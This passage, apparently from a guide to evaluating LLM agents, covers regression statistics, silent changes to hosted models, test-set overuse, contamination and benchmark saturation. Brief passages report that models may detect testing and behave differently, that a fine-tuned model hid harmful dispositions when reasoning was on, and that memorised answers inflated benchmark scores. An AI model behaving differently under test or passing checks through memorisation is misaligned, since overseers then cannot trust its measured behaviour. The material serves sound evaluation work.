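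*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test for teams that only want to know whether a model has declined. The adapted test calculates how often chance alone would make at least this many of the flips negative. If the shop's numbers were reversed, with 70 negative flips and 50 positive, the probability would be about 4%, which is fairly good evidence of a decline. Kübler and colleagues applied the test to a Llama model after compressing some of the numbers it stores and computes while running. Accuracy fell by only 0.79 points across several benchmarks, but chance alone would produce flips that lopsided about twice in 100,000 tries.

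McNemar's test checks only for a net change. In the shop's original example, fewer than half of the flips are negative, so the test does not indicate a decline even if all 50 broken tasks are genuine regressions involving damaged goods. The team still has to read the negative flips and check whether they cluster in one kind of task.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

Before running a comparison, a team can work out how many tasks it needs. With the usual 5% threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall (80% power), the formula is

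N = 7.85 × variance ÷ fall²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², and the variance describes how much the difference between the versions varies from task to task. Suppose the shop wants to detect a fall from 80% to 77%, about the size of the drop that Anthropic found in Claude Code.

If each version gets its own set of tasks, the variance is 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.337. The shop then needs 7.85 × 0.337 ÷ 0.03², or about 2,900 tasks per version.

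If both versions run the same tasks and 10% of them flip, the variance is 0.10 − 0.03² = 0.099, and the shop needs about 870 tasks. It would need about 1,740 if 20% flipped and about 430 if 5% did. Random flips therefore make a suite less sensitive, even though they cancel out in the total.

The saving from pairing is usually smaller than in this example. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that pairing cut the required number of tasks by a median factor of 2.15. Kotawala also warns about the common shortcut of applying the textbook correction for pairing to the sample size from a standard calculator. Several of these calculators assume unpaired data, and the corrected number can then be half of what is needed, such as 515 tasks instead of 1,028 in one example.

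These formulas assume that the tasks are independent, but related tasks often fail together. On MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions, Kotawala found that four of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten were too small for the benchmark to resolve. The number rose to six when the analysis accounted for similarities among questions on the same subject. Twenty paraphrases of one refund request provide much less information than 20 different requests.

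Small suites can detect only large changes. If the results of ten out of 100 tasks change between versions, at least nine must change from pass to fail for McNemar's test to show a statistically significant decline. That is a net fall of eight percentage points.

Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by removing tasks that are unlikely to flip. They cut MMLU-Pro almost in half while keeping most of the tasks that did flip. This makes sense for compression, where the new model is a slightly altered copy of the old one. It is riskier for a regression suite that must cover model changes, since Sheng and Lu found that the old model's confidence poorly predicted which programming tasks would break.

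### A verdict of "inconclusive"

Comparing two versions of an agent is more expensive because one trial may involve dozens of steps. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) estimates that running 50 tasks 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 if a complex run costs $5 to $15.

*AgentAssay* is a testing framework that adds a third verdict, inconclusive, to pass and fail. To check an agent against a required pass rate, it calculates a 95% confidence interval for the agent's pass rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the requirement and fails if the whole interval is below it. If the requirement is 85%, an agent that passes 45 of 50 trials gets an inconclusive verdict because its interval is about 79% to 96%. The verdict is still inconclusive with 90 passes in 100 trials, but with 180 in 200 the lower end of the interval reaches 85.1% and the agent passes.

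*AgentAssay* reports a regression only if the drop in performance is both statistically significant and at least as large as a minimum the team chose beforehand. If the drop isn't significant, the new version passes only if the test had enough trials to detect a drop of that minimum size, and otherwise the result is inconclusive. This guards against the common mistake of concluding that nothing broke because a small test found no significant difference.

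To save trials, the framework can use a sequential test, which checks the evidence after every trial. Suppose the team wants to distinguish a 90% pass rate from 80%, with at most a 5% chance of failing a good agent and a 10% chance of passing a bad one. The score starts at zero. Each pass lowers it by 0.118 and each failure raises it by 0.693. Testing stops with a pass at −2.25 or a fail at 2.89. Twenty straight passes are enough to pass the agent, and five straight failures are enough to fail it. By Bhardwaj's formulas, the test takes about 54 trials on average whether the true rate is 90% or 80%, compared with about 100 for a test of fixed length. (The paper's own example gives 34 for the second case, which doesn't match its formula.)

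Bhardwaj's experiments provide little evidence of how well the framework detects a loss of quality. The sequential test used 78% fewer trials than a fixed run of 100, but every agent passed every time, so testing always stopped at the earliest opportunity. The paper also reports 86% power for a method that compares "fingerprints" of agents' behavior, such as the number of tokens and the pattern of steps. Since no pass rate fell, that figure measures how well the method detects changes in behavior, which may be harmless. Bhardwaj has yet to publish experiments that break agents on purpose and measure how often the framework detects the damage.

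### Perfect scores and single failures

An agent can pass every trial in a small test and still have a substantial failure rate. If its failure rate is f, the chance that it passes all of 50 independent trials is (1 − f)^50, which is 5% when f is 5.8%. So after 50 trials with no failures, the team can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 6%. To be equally confident that it is below 1%, the team needs 299 trials with no failures.

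Large suites have the opposite problem, because even a very reliable agent will usually fail something. If an agent passes each of 200 independent tasks 99% of the time, the chance that it passes all of them is

0.99^200 = 0.134

A rule that blocks a release after any failure would therefore block an unchanged agent 87% of the time. Engineers would soon ignore the rule or rerun the suite until the agent passed.

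A common compromise is to rerun each failed task once and block the release only if it fails again. This blocks the unchanged agent 2% of the time. But if an update cuts one task's pass rate from 99% to 70%, the rule catches the drop only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. A better rule is to rerun each failed task ten times and block the release if two or more of the reruns fail. That blocks the unchanged agent about 1% of the time and catches the damaged task about 26% of the time. Most misses now happen because the damaged task passes its first run, which it still does 70% of the time. A team that can't accept those odds for a particular task, such as refusing a refund to someone who fails the identity check, has to run that task many times from the start.

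## Prompts fitted to one model, and hosted models that change without notice

People mostly write prompts by trying a wording, reading the answers and keeping what works, so the finished prompt suits the model they tried it on. Another model may respond differently to the same wording and do worse. A test score therefore applies to a prompt and a model together, and it can change when either one does.

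### Testing the prompt and the model together

For their study of toxic comments, Ma and colleagues wrote four prompts and ran each on all five OpenAI models, which date from 2022 and 2023. One prompt explained in detail what counts as toxic. Another gave a short instruction and two labeled examples. On text-davinci-003, which OpenAI was about to retire, the detailed prompt got 93.8% of 1,000 comments right and the prompt with examples got 93.3%. On the newer gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the detailed prompt scored 73.3% and the prompt with examples scored 82.0%. The detailed prompt had been the best of the four on every earlier model, so a team could have chosen it after careful testing and still had the weaker prompt after switching to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

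Only 41 of the comments were toxic, so a program that always answered "non-toxic" would have scored 95.9%, better than any prompt on any of the models. Most of the newer model's mistakes must also have been false alarms. With the detailed prompt it made 267 mistakes, of which at most 41 could be missed toxic comments, so it flagged at least 226 harmless ones. The older model made only 62 mistakes of any kind. The newer model may have recognized toxicity as well as the older one but applied the label more readily.

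Commey kept the models fixed and changed the prompt. Two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, each did three tasks with 30 cases per task. They extracted data as JSON (a strict format that software can read), answered questions from documents and cited their sources, and followed instructions such as those on format and length. Commey started from a plain baseline prompt and tried four additions: a short reminder to follow instructions, a list of generic rules, a full "improved" system prompt, and general guidance worded to avoid conflict with the task. The table shows how many of the 30 cases passed.

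| Model and task | Baseline | Reminder | Generic rules | Full system prompt | Non-conflicting guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, extraction | 0 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama 3, cited answers | 19 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3, instructions | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5, extraction | 4 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen 2.5, cited answers | 26 | 24 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen 2.5, instructions | 20 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

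With the generic rules, Qwen passed 17 fewer cited-answer cases and 18 more extraction cases. Its total only fell from 50 out of 90 to 48, so a team that looked only at the total would have seen little change. The total is even more misleading with the full system prompt, which raised it to 65 while cited answers fell from 26 to 16. Llama passed three more cited-answer cases with the same generic rules, but that could easily be luck.

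A fall from 26 to 9 would be very unlikely by chance alone. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.001 or less, no matter how many individual cases switched between passing and failing. But Commey made half of the citation cases by varying the other half, so the cases are less independent than the test assumes. The checks looked only for citation markers and expected words, so some of the failed answers may have been accurate.

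Both studies used models that are weak by current standards, and stronger models may be less sensitive to wording. But wording still affects stronger models, as Anthropic found when it limited the length of Claude Code's answers.

When the shop considers a new model, it should run its current prompt and a few alternatives on both the old model and the new one. The team has had months to fit the current prompt to the old model, so if it tries only that prompt, the new model may look worse than it is. Ma and colleagues also recommend keeping old versions of prompts, since one of them may suit the next model better.

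### What changed in GPT-4 in 2023

Teams know when they switch models, but a hosted model can change without their knowledge. Many people first heard of this from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Developers could request either version by its dated name, but anyone using the undated name gpt-3.5-turbo moved to the newer version automatically.

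In the first version of the paper, Chen and colleagues reported their most striking result, that GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Some headlines said ChatGPT was getting stupider. Zou was more cautious. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, he said it was very hard to say in general whether the models were improving or declining.

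Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 test numbers were prime. When they tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version called nearly all of them prime and the June version called nearly all of them composite. Neither version was actually checking whether the numbers were prime. The March version typically listed the possible divisors and then gave an answer without dividing by any of them. So the test had mostly measured which answer each version tended to guess.

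Chen and colleagues then revised the paper, using 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% for the March version to 51.1%. The March score does not establish that the model had any real ability. A model that called a number composite if it ended in an even digit or a 5, and prime otherwise, would also score about 84%, because about two-thirds of the composites in the range they used, 1,000 to 20,000, end that way. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with small factors, which may be why they found no ability.

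The June version had also stopped writing out its reasoning. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4, even though the prompt included an instruction to think step by step. The same change occurred on a puzzle about the digits of numbers, where accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%. Without that instruction, the March version scored 27.0% on this puzzle and the June version scored 32.0%. This suggests that accuracy fell because GPT-4 no longer wrote out its reasoning.

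The clearest case was programming. The researchers sent GPT-4's answers to 50 easy problems directly to a website that runs and tests code. The share that passed fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which display neatly in a chat window but aren't valid Python. With the marks removed, the March version still passed 52% and the June version passed 70%, so GPT-4 had become better at programming even though the original score had dropped sharply.

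Formatting can also exaggerate an improvement. GPT-4's score on a question-answering agent built with the LangChain toolkit rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In one example, the March version had found the right answer, but the agent's software couldn't read the format.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do with a suitable prompt, from its behavior, which is what it does with a particular prompt. Fine-tuning, the cheaper training that providers repeat after a model's main training, can change behavior a lot without removing a capability. They found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost any capabilities, but acknowledge that this is little comfort to someone whose product has stopped working. If a program runs GPT-4's code without first removing the formatting marks, those marks break the program just as bad code would.

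The tests detected a real change, but the score was wrongly labeled as a measure of programming ability, and the label affects what a team does next. If GPT-4 had lost the ability to program, it would have made sense to stay on the March version. Since it had only added formatting marks, a team could remove them with a line of code and benefit from the newer version's better programming. A suite can make this difference easier to see by scoring the content and format of each answer separately.

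### Pinning a version

The simplest protection is pinning, which means requesting a dated version of a model, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, instead of a general name that the provider can redirect to a different version. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how the unpinned gpt-5-chat-latest responded to simulated users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, and repeated the test two months later under the same name. The balance between harmful and helpful behavior had reversed. OpenAI provides that name to let developers follow the model in ChatGPT, so some change was to be expected, but developers couldn't tell from the name when it happened.

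Pinning only postpones the problem, because providers retire old versions. OpenAI calls a model deprecated once it announces the model's retirement, and stops accepting requests for it after a shutdown date. Private DevOps, a technical website, reports that on June 11, 2026, OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would retire six dated versions, including gpt-5-2025-08-07. From December 11, requests for them will return an error. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Clarification needed*, lists GPT-5.5 as the recommended replacement for gpt-5-2025-08-07. Anyone who pinned that version has to test their prompts on a newer model by OpenAI's deadline.

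This is still better than in 2023, when Narayanan and Kapoor complained that OpenAI kept dated versions for only a few months. Other models have changed faster. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), a study of whether models will try to persuade people on harmful topics, reports that Google's Gemini endpoints (the addresses developers send requests to) changed twice while the researchers were designing the test.

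Pinning a model version also doesn't freeze the software that runs the model, and that software caused Anthropic's serving faults in 2025. And a provider can put a different model behind a name that looks like it refers to an exact version, as one did in January 2026.

### Detecting a change from outside

To find out whether its hosted model has changed since last month, the shop needs to compare a batch of answers from then with a batch of new answers to the same prompt. A single different answer wouldn't prove that the model had changed, because even an unchanged model can answer the same prompt differently.

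For example, the shop might send a message from a customer who wants to return an opened bag of dog food, 100 times in each month, and sort the replies by what the agent does:

| Reply | First month | Second month | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers a refund | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Offers an exchange | 25% | 25% | 0 points |
| Asks for the order number | 10% | 28% | 18 points |
| Passes the customer to a person | 5% | 2% | 3 points |

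A common measure of the gap is the total variation distance, which Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, define as half the sum of the differences:

½ × (0.15 + 0 + 0.18 + 0.03) = 0.18

So 18% of one month's replies would have to move to another row to match the other month's percentages. The distance is 0 when the two sets of percentages are identical and 1 when the two months have no kind of reply in common.

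Even an unchanged model would rarely give a distance of exactly zero. To measure how much chance contributes, the shop can shuffle all 200 replies, split them into two piles of 100, and calculate the distance between the piles. Over a thousand shuffles, the distance will average about 0.09 and reach 0.18 only 2% or 3% of the time, so the model has probably changed. Statisticians call this method a two-sample test. Chen and colleagues also compared each version of GPT-3.5 with itself. On an opinion survey, 27% of its answers changed between March and June, but reruns of the same version disagreed only 2.8% of the time for one version and 7.0% for the other.

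Sorting replies into a few categories becomes difficult when they are long and varied. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, instead count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character or token. They then calculate

distance = average similarity within batch 1 + average similarity within batch 2 − 2 × average similarity between the batches

If the model hasn't changed, two answers from different batches should be about as similar as two from the same batch, so the result should be close to zero. With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as storing the weights less precisely to save money. When the researchers applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those from Meta's published weights.

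*AgentProv* (2026) applies the same kind of test to the tools an agent chooses. The shop could compare how often its agent looks up an order, issues a refund or asks a person for help. This should be more informative than comparing wording, because the agent moves money through tool calls.

These tests need many answers, so running them every hour is expensive. Some providers return the model's probabilities for the leading candidates for each token, which contain much more information than the token itself. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", request one token, and average the logarithms of these probabilities over several requests. They then use a shuffling test like the one above to compare the averages from two periods. In experiments, this could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Checking hourly would cost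 $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 were in models with openly published weights, which users might expect to be the most stable, and none were on the 19 endpoints that OpenAI ran itself. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, so nobody outside those companies knows how many of the suspected changes were real.

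Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many providers, returned these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for the rest, which uses prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. At temperature zero, rounding differences decide between them, so an unchanged model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. Even a small change to the weights tends to break the tie, and the model then returns the same token every time. If the two tokens had appeared equally often before, the total variation distance between the old and new outputs is 0.5.

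They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One provider, Together AI, confirmed one of these changes in its public changelog. On January 29, 2026, it had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a different model twice the size. A developer who requested the exact version and didn't read the changelog could have missed the switch.

### Whether a change matters

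The shop can't tell from any of these distances whether its agent has become better or worse. In the dog food example, most of the change came from the agent asking for the order number more often, which the shop may welcome as a precaution against fraud. If the agent had begun insulting those customers instead, the distance would have been 0.18 or more, and the test would have flagged the change in much the same way.

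Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest also giving each kind of reply a cost and calculating the average. If passing a customer to a person costs the shop $5 and the other replies cost nothing, the average cost falls from $0.25 to $0.10 per conversation, so by this measure the change was an improvement. But this result depends on the costs, which someone at the shop has to choose.

The size of a real change is also an imperfect guide to its importance. On programming problems, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between the distance between two endpoints and the difference in their accuracy (an R² of 0.392). Some pairs gave very different answers but were about equally accurate, often because both failed nearly every problem in different ways. One of the 37 alarms in the log-probability study probably came from a superficial change in how the provider converted tokens to text,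 since the probabilities had stayed the same.

A very sensitive test will eventually detect differences too small to matter. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) develops an alternative in which the user chooses how large a difference to tolerate, then tests for evidence that the actual difference is smaller. This helps with trivial changes, but the tolerance is still a distance between outputs, and a model can make a serious new mistake while staying within it.

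Tests can also miss important changes. A check on the first token won't detect that a provider shortens answers at busy times. The settings used in a test can hide a change too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a small reasoning model fine-tuned on medical advice, some of it harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers to the test questions looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice it was trained on was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behavior worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. A team that tests only with reasoning on could miss a problem that appears when someone turns it off to save money.

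Chauvin and colleagues therefore recommend using their cheap checks to trigger more thorough testing. When a provider updates a model without notice, an alarm gives the team a reason to rerun its fixed suite. In the log-probability study, suspected changes occurred about 0.86 times per endpoint per year. At that rate, a team that uses one hosted model would rerun its suite about one extra time a year, and could check the failures to see whether the change had affected its customers.

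## How a suite loses value through repeated use

A suite can lose value when people act on its results. If the shop's team uses its 200 test tasks to choose prompts and decide which faults to fix, the agent can become better at those tasks than at the customer requests they stand for. This is called overfitting, and the score can keep rising after customers stop seeing any improvement. Rerunning a suite only to check whether a hosted model has changed does not harm the suite. A suite can also become too easy, or leak into the data that model developers train on.

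### Choosing the best of many prompts

Suppose the team writes 50 prompts and runs each one on the 200 tasks. All 50 are equally good, with a true pass rate of 80%. Each measured pass rate has a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200) = 0.028

or 2.8 points. Some prompts will score above 80% by luck, and the team will naturally pick the highest. The largest of 50 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 2.25 standard errors above the mean, so the winner will score about 86%. Its true rate is still 80%. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is usually the one who overestimated the most.

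The effect is smaller in practice because all the prompts run on the same tasks. If the 200 tasks happen to be easy, every score rises together, which doesn't help one prompt beat another. Only the tasks on which prompts get different results can do that. If two typical prompts differ on a share d of n tasks, the winner's advantage from luck is roughly

2.25 × √(d ÷ 2n)

Independent results would differ on 32% of tasks, which gives the same 6-point advantage as before. Fifty variants of one prompt might differ on only 8% of tasks, which would reduce the advantage to about 3 points.

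*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) reports this kind of similarity among 66 image classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% you would expect if their mistakes were independent. By the formula above, that would cut the advantage from luck by a little over a third.

Inflation can still be large with small suites. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the software adopted the best one if it beat the current version on a set of selection tasks. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 tasks not used for selection. With 16 selection tasks, the final score on those tasks was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the 600. With 256, it was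 1 to 5 points higher.

The same problem appeared in GEPA, a program that improves prompts automatically. When it used 16 tasks to select a prompt for sorting bank customers' questions, scores rose by 18.8 points on those tasks but by only 1.2 points on 600 others. On school math, GEPA's scores showed a gain of 6.2 points for a prompt that was actually 0.9 points worse.

An inflated score can still lead to a good choice. On another task, sorting general questions by type, GEPA's real gain was 18.5 points with 16 selection tasks and 19.0 with 256, so the small set exaggerated the benefit but picked about as good a prompt. Small sets can also miss real differences. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompt variants each got 16 of 24 development examples right but differed by more than 8 points on 120 new ones.

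The simplest correction is to score both the original prompt and the winner on tasks that nobody used to choose between them. Hu and Tang found that 64 such tasks removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still too large to confirm a gain of a few points, which they estimate would take a few hundred tasks. If an LLM judge scores the outputs, its inconsistency adds random error. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) suggests averaging repeated scores to reduce this error, but averaging can't correct for an unrepresentative set of tasks.

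### Learning from each score

In the first example, the team wrote all 50 prompts before seeing any results. More often, a developer reads the failures, edits the prompt and runs the suite again. Each attempt then depends on earlier results (statisticians call this adaptive reuse), and the score can become misleading much faster.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how fast a suite can lose value through repeated use by describing an attack on a machine-learning competition. For example, if the competition has a hidden list of 4,000 yes-or-no answers, an attacker could submit 400 lists of random guesses, keep those that score above 50%, and combine them by majority vote. The vote adds up the small advantages over chance in the lists that were kept. The combined list should score about 57%, while the best single list would score about 52%. On new questions, both would be right half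 the time.

The paper's remedy, also called the Ladder, is to publish a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the competitor sees the previous best. Suppose the best score so far is 80% and the margin is 4 points. If a new prompt scores 83%, the competitor still sees 80%. If it scores 84.5%, the competitor sees 84%, because the Ladder also rounds to the nearest multiple of the margin. The attack mostly fails because it relies on tiny differences that the competitor no longer sees. The possible error grows with the square root of the number of submissions under ordinary scoring, but no faster than the logarithm under the Ladder. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies the square root by ten but only doubles the logarithm.

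This would be a frustrating way to debug a support agent, because developers need to read the failures. It makes more sense for a separate set of tasks that the team uses only to approve releases.

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, describe a system that gives each test set a budget of uses. The team says how many versions it wants to test and how accurate the results must be, and the system calculates how many tasks it needs. When the budget runs out, an alarm tells the team to supply a new test set, and developers can have the old one to work with. If developers see only "pass" or "fail" after each of H versions, the number of tasks for a simple accuracy threshold is

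n = (H × ln 2 − ln δ) ÷ (2 × ε²)

where ε is the tolerance and δ is the accepted chance of a wrong measurement. For 32 versions, a tolerance of 5 points and a δ of 0.0001, the team needs 6,279 tasks. For a tolerance of 1 point, it needs about 157,000. The H × ln 2 term allows for everything developers might do with the results, since 32 passes and fails can occur in 2^32 different sequences. If the system hides the results from developers, 2,536 tasks are enough for the 5-point tolerance.

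A team can also tell developers whenever a version fails and still need fewer tasks, if it replaces the test set as soon as a version passes. Until then, developers have learned only that every version failed, so the system needs no more tasks than if it hid the results.

The shop has too few tasks for these guarantees to be much use. With 200 tasks and a δ of 0.05, the same formula guarantees only that scores are accurate to within 25 points after 32 uses. But the formula covers the worst possible sequence of prompts, including prompts chosen to fool the test, which real developers aren't trying to do.

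### Evidence that reuse often does little harm

Two large studies found much less overfitting than the theory allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedures as closely as they could to rebuild the test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two photo collections on which researchers had competed for almost a decade. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet images and by 3 to 15 points on those for CIFAR-10.

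The details suggest that overfitting did not cause this drop. If researchers had been tuning their models to the old images, the newest models should have lost the most. Instead, the best models lost less than older ones, and the rankings hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

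Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, studied 120 Kaggle competitions. Competitors repeatedly see their scores on one part of the test set, while a hidden part determines the final ranking. Some competitions had tens of thousands of submissions, yet the scores on the two parts usually agreed closely. Even among the top submissions, any overfitting was typically less than one point of accuracy. The exceptions were mostly competitions with very small test sets or flawed splits between the two parts.

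A likely reason, offered by Blum and Hardt, is that people who change course only after a clear improvement are unknowingly following the Ladder's rule. The similarity that Mania and colleagues measured between models probably also helps.

It's unclear how far this applies to a team tuning an agent. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting, and the shop has 200. The shop's developers can also read every failed conversation and write a prompt rule for it, whereas Kaggle competitors can't see the hidden answers.

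Teams also tend to look at many scores. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that Blum and Hardt's protection weakens when there are several ways to be the best. One prompt may set a record for refunds, another for tone and a third for some weighted average, and each record gives developers more information about the test set. If the number of criteria is fixed, the required test set size grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If users can weight the criteria as they like, and the number of criteria also grows with that logarithm, the test set may have to grow with the square root of the number of submissions.

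Allouah and Duchi attacked four collections of language-model tests to see whether repeated submissions could produce a false winner, meaning a system that ranks first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. Their program randomly chose which of two models answered each question, then combined the choices that scored well. When the program received an overall score only if it set a new record, it produced a false winner in 49% of trials on average. The figure was 95% when it received separate scores for each kind of task, for every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every kind. These were deliberate attacks with 2,048 to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

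For a team that tries a few dozen prompts, the size of the suite is probably the bigger worry. With 16 tasks, Hu and Tang's software produced errors of 13 points or more just by keeping whatever scored best, without any deliberate attack.

### Faults that the suite can't find

Even when luck plays no part in the scores, a suite finds fewer faults as a team fixes the ones it exposes. Suppose the shop's agent has 100 faults and the suite exposes 60. Once the team fixes those 60, the agent passes every test, but it still has 40 faults that customers can run into and the suite doesn't detect. In the 1990 edition of *Software Testing Techniques*, the software engineer Boris Beizer called this the pesticide paradox, comparing the bugs that remain to insects that survive repeated spraying with the same chemical.

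The suite is still worth running, because a later change may bring back some of the 60 faults. But a long series of perfect scores provides very little information about the other 40, and the team needs different tests to find those.

Fixing the faults that a suite measures in an AI agent can also create new ones that it doesn't measure. Anthropic gives the example of a team that tests only whether an agent searches the web when it should, and may end up with an agent that searches for almost everything. Anthropic's tests for its own web search feature therefore included questions that the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. If the shop tests whether its agent refuses improper refunds, it also needs to test whether the agent grants refunds to similar customers who deserve them.

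### Test tasks in the training data

The image classifiers in the 2019 studies learned from photos that were separate from the test photos. Language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, where many test sets and their answers are public. The presence of test tasks or close copies in a model's training data is called contamination. A contaminated model may reproduce a memorized answer that it couldn't have worked out.

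*Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) shows how misleading scores can be after a model is trained on public test sets. A small version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, got strong leaderboard scores this way without comparable general ability.

There is also good evidence of contamination in leading models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines 500 problems from public software projects. In each, a model has to fix a reported fault, and hidden tests check the fix. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem description didn't ask for. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned that a later version of the software might have added the setting.

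OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about what they remembered of the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks, and Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check for this in the strongest cases. The evidence that the models had seen some of the problems is convincing, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points this added to their scores.

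*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) comes closer to an estimate. Across 20 test sets, some base models (models before the final training that turns them into assistants) reproduced complete questions and answers. Giving no credit for these questions substantially lowered some scores and changed the ranking. This may lower scores too much, since a model might have solved some of the leaked questions anyway.

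New questions don't fully solve the problem. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) distinguishes contamination from overtraining on a particular kind of task. A developer who trains a model on thousands of simulated product returns may raise its score on the shop's suite without using any of the suite's tasks. The model would also do well on new simulated returns, but it might do no better than before with real customers. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, and new tasks don't prevent this if they look as artificial as the old ones.

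The shop's own suite is less likely to be contaminated than a public one because its tasks have never been online. The team can still contaminate it by copying test conversations into the prompt as examples or using them to fine-tune a model.

### Scores with little room to rise

A suite is saturated when an agent passes nearly all of its solvable tasks. That is the aim of a regression suite, but in a capability suite it hides improvement. Anthropic describes how Qodo, which makes code review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests asked for code in a single attempt, while the model's gains were on longer and more complex work. Qodo then built tests in which the model worked as an agent, and these showed the improvement much more clearly.

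Anthropic sells the model and gives no scores, so this is only an illustration. It also suggests that a team that changes its tests whenever a new model disappoints could eventually find an improvement in almost any model. The team should choose new tasks because its users need them, ideally before seeing how the new model performs.

SWE-bench Verified had a similar problem. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. It audited 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the description never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

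That means about 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the full set. If models could never pass those, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best result. But a model that has memorized the original fix can pass an unfair test, so contamination can raise scores above this limit. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set in which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination.

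The replacement suite didn't stay useful for long either. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that leading models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on the suite's 731 public tasks in eight months. A new audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the suite. If 30% are broken, passing every sound task would earn only 70%, so at least 10 of the 80.3 points must have come from broken tasks. Models could pass broken tasks because some of the tests accepted incomplete fixes, and models may also have guessed or remembered requirements that the task descriptions left out.

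*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) lists several other well-known test sets that needed successors within two years, and notes that the successors are already approaching their own limits. It also points out that any task precise enough to grade automatically is precise enough to train on. A company's private suite is a less attractive target for such training, but its capability tasks can become too easy just as quickly when the team adopts a better model.

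### Private tasks and new tasks
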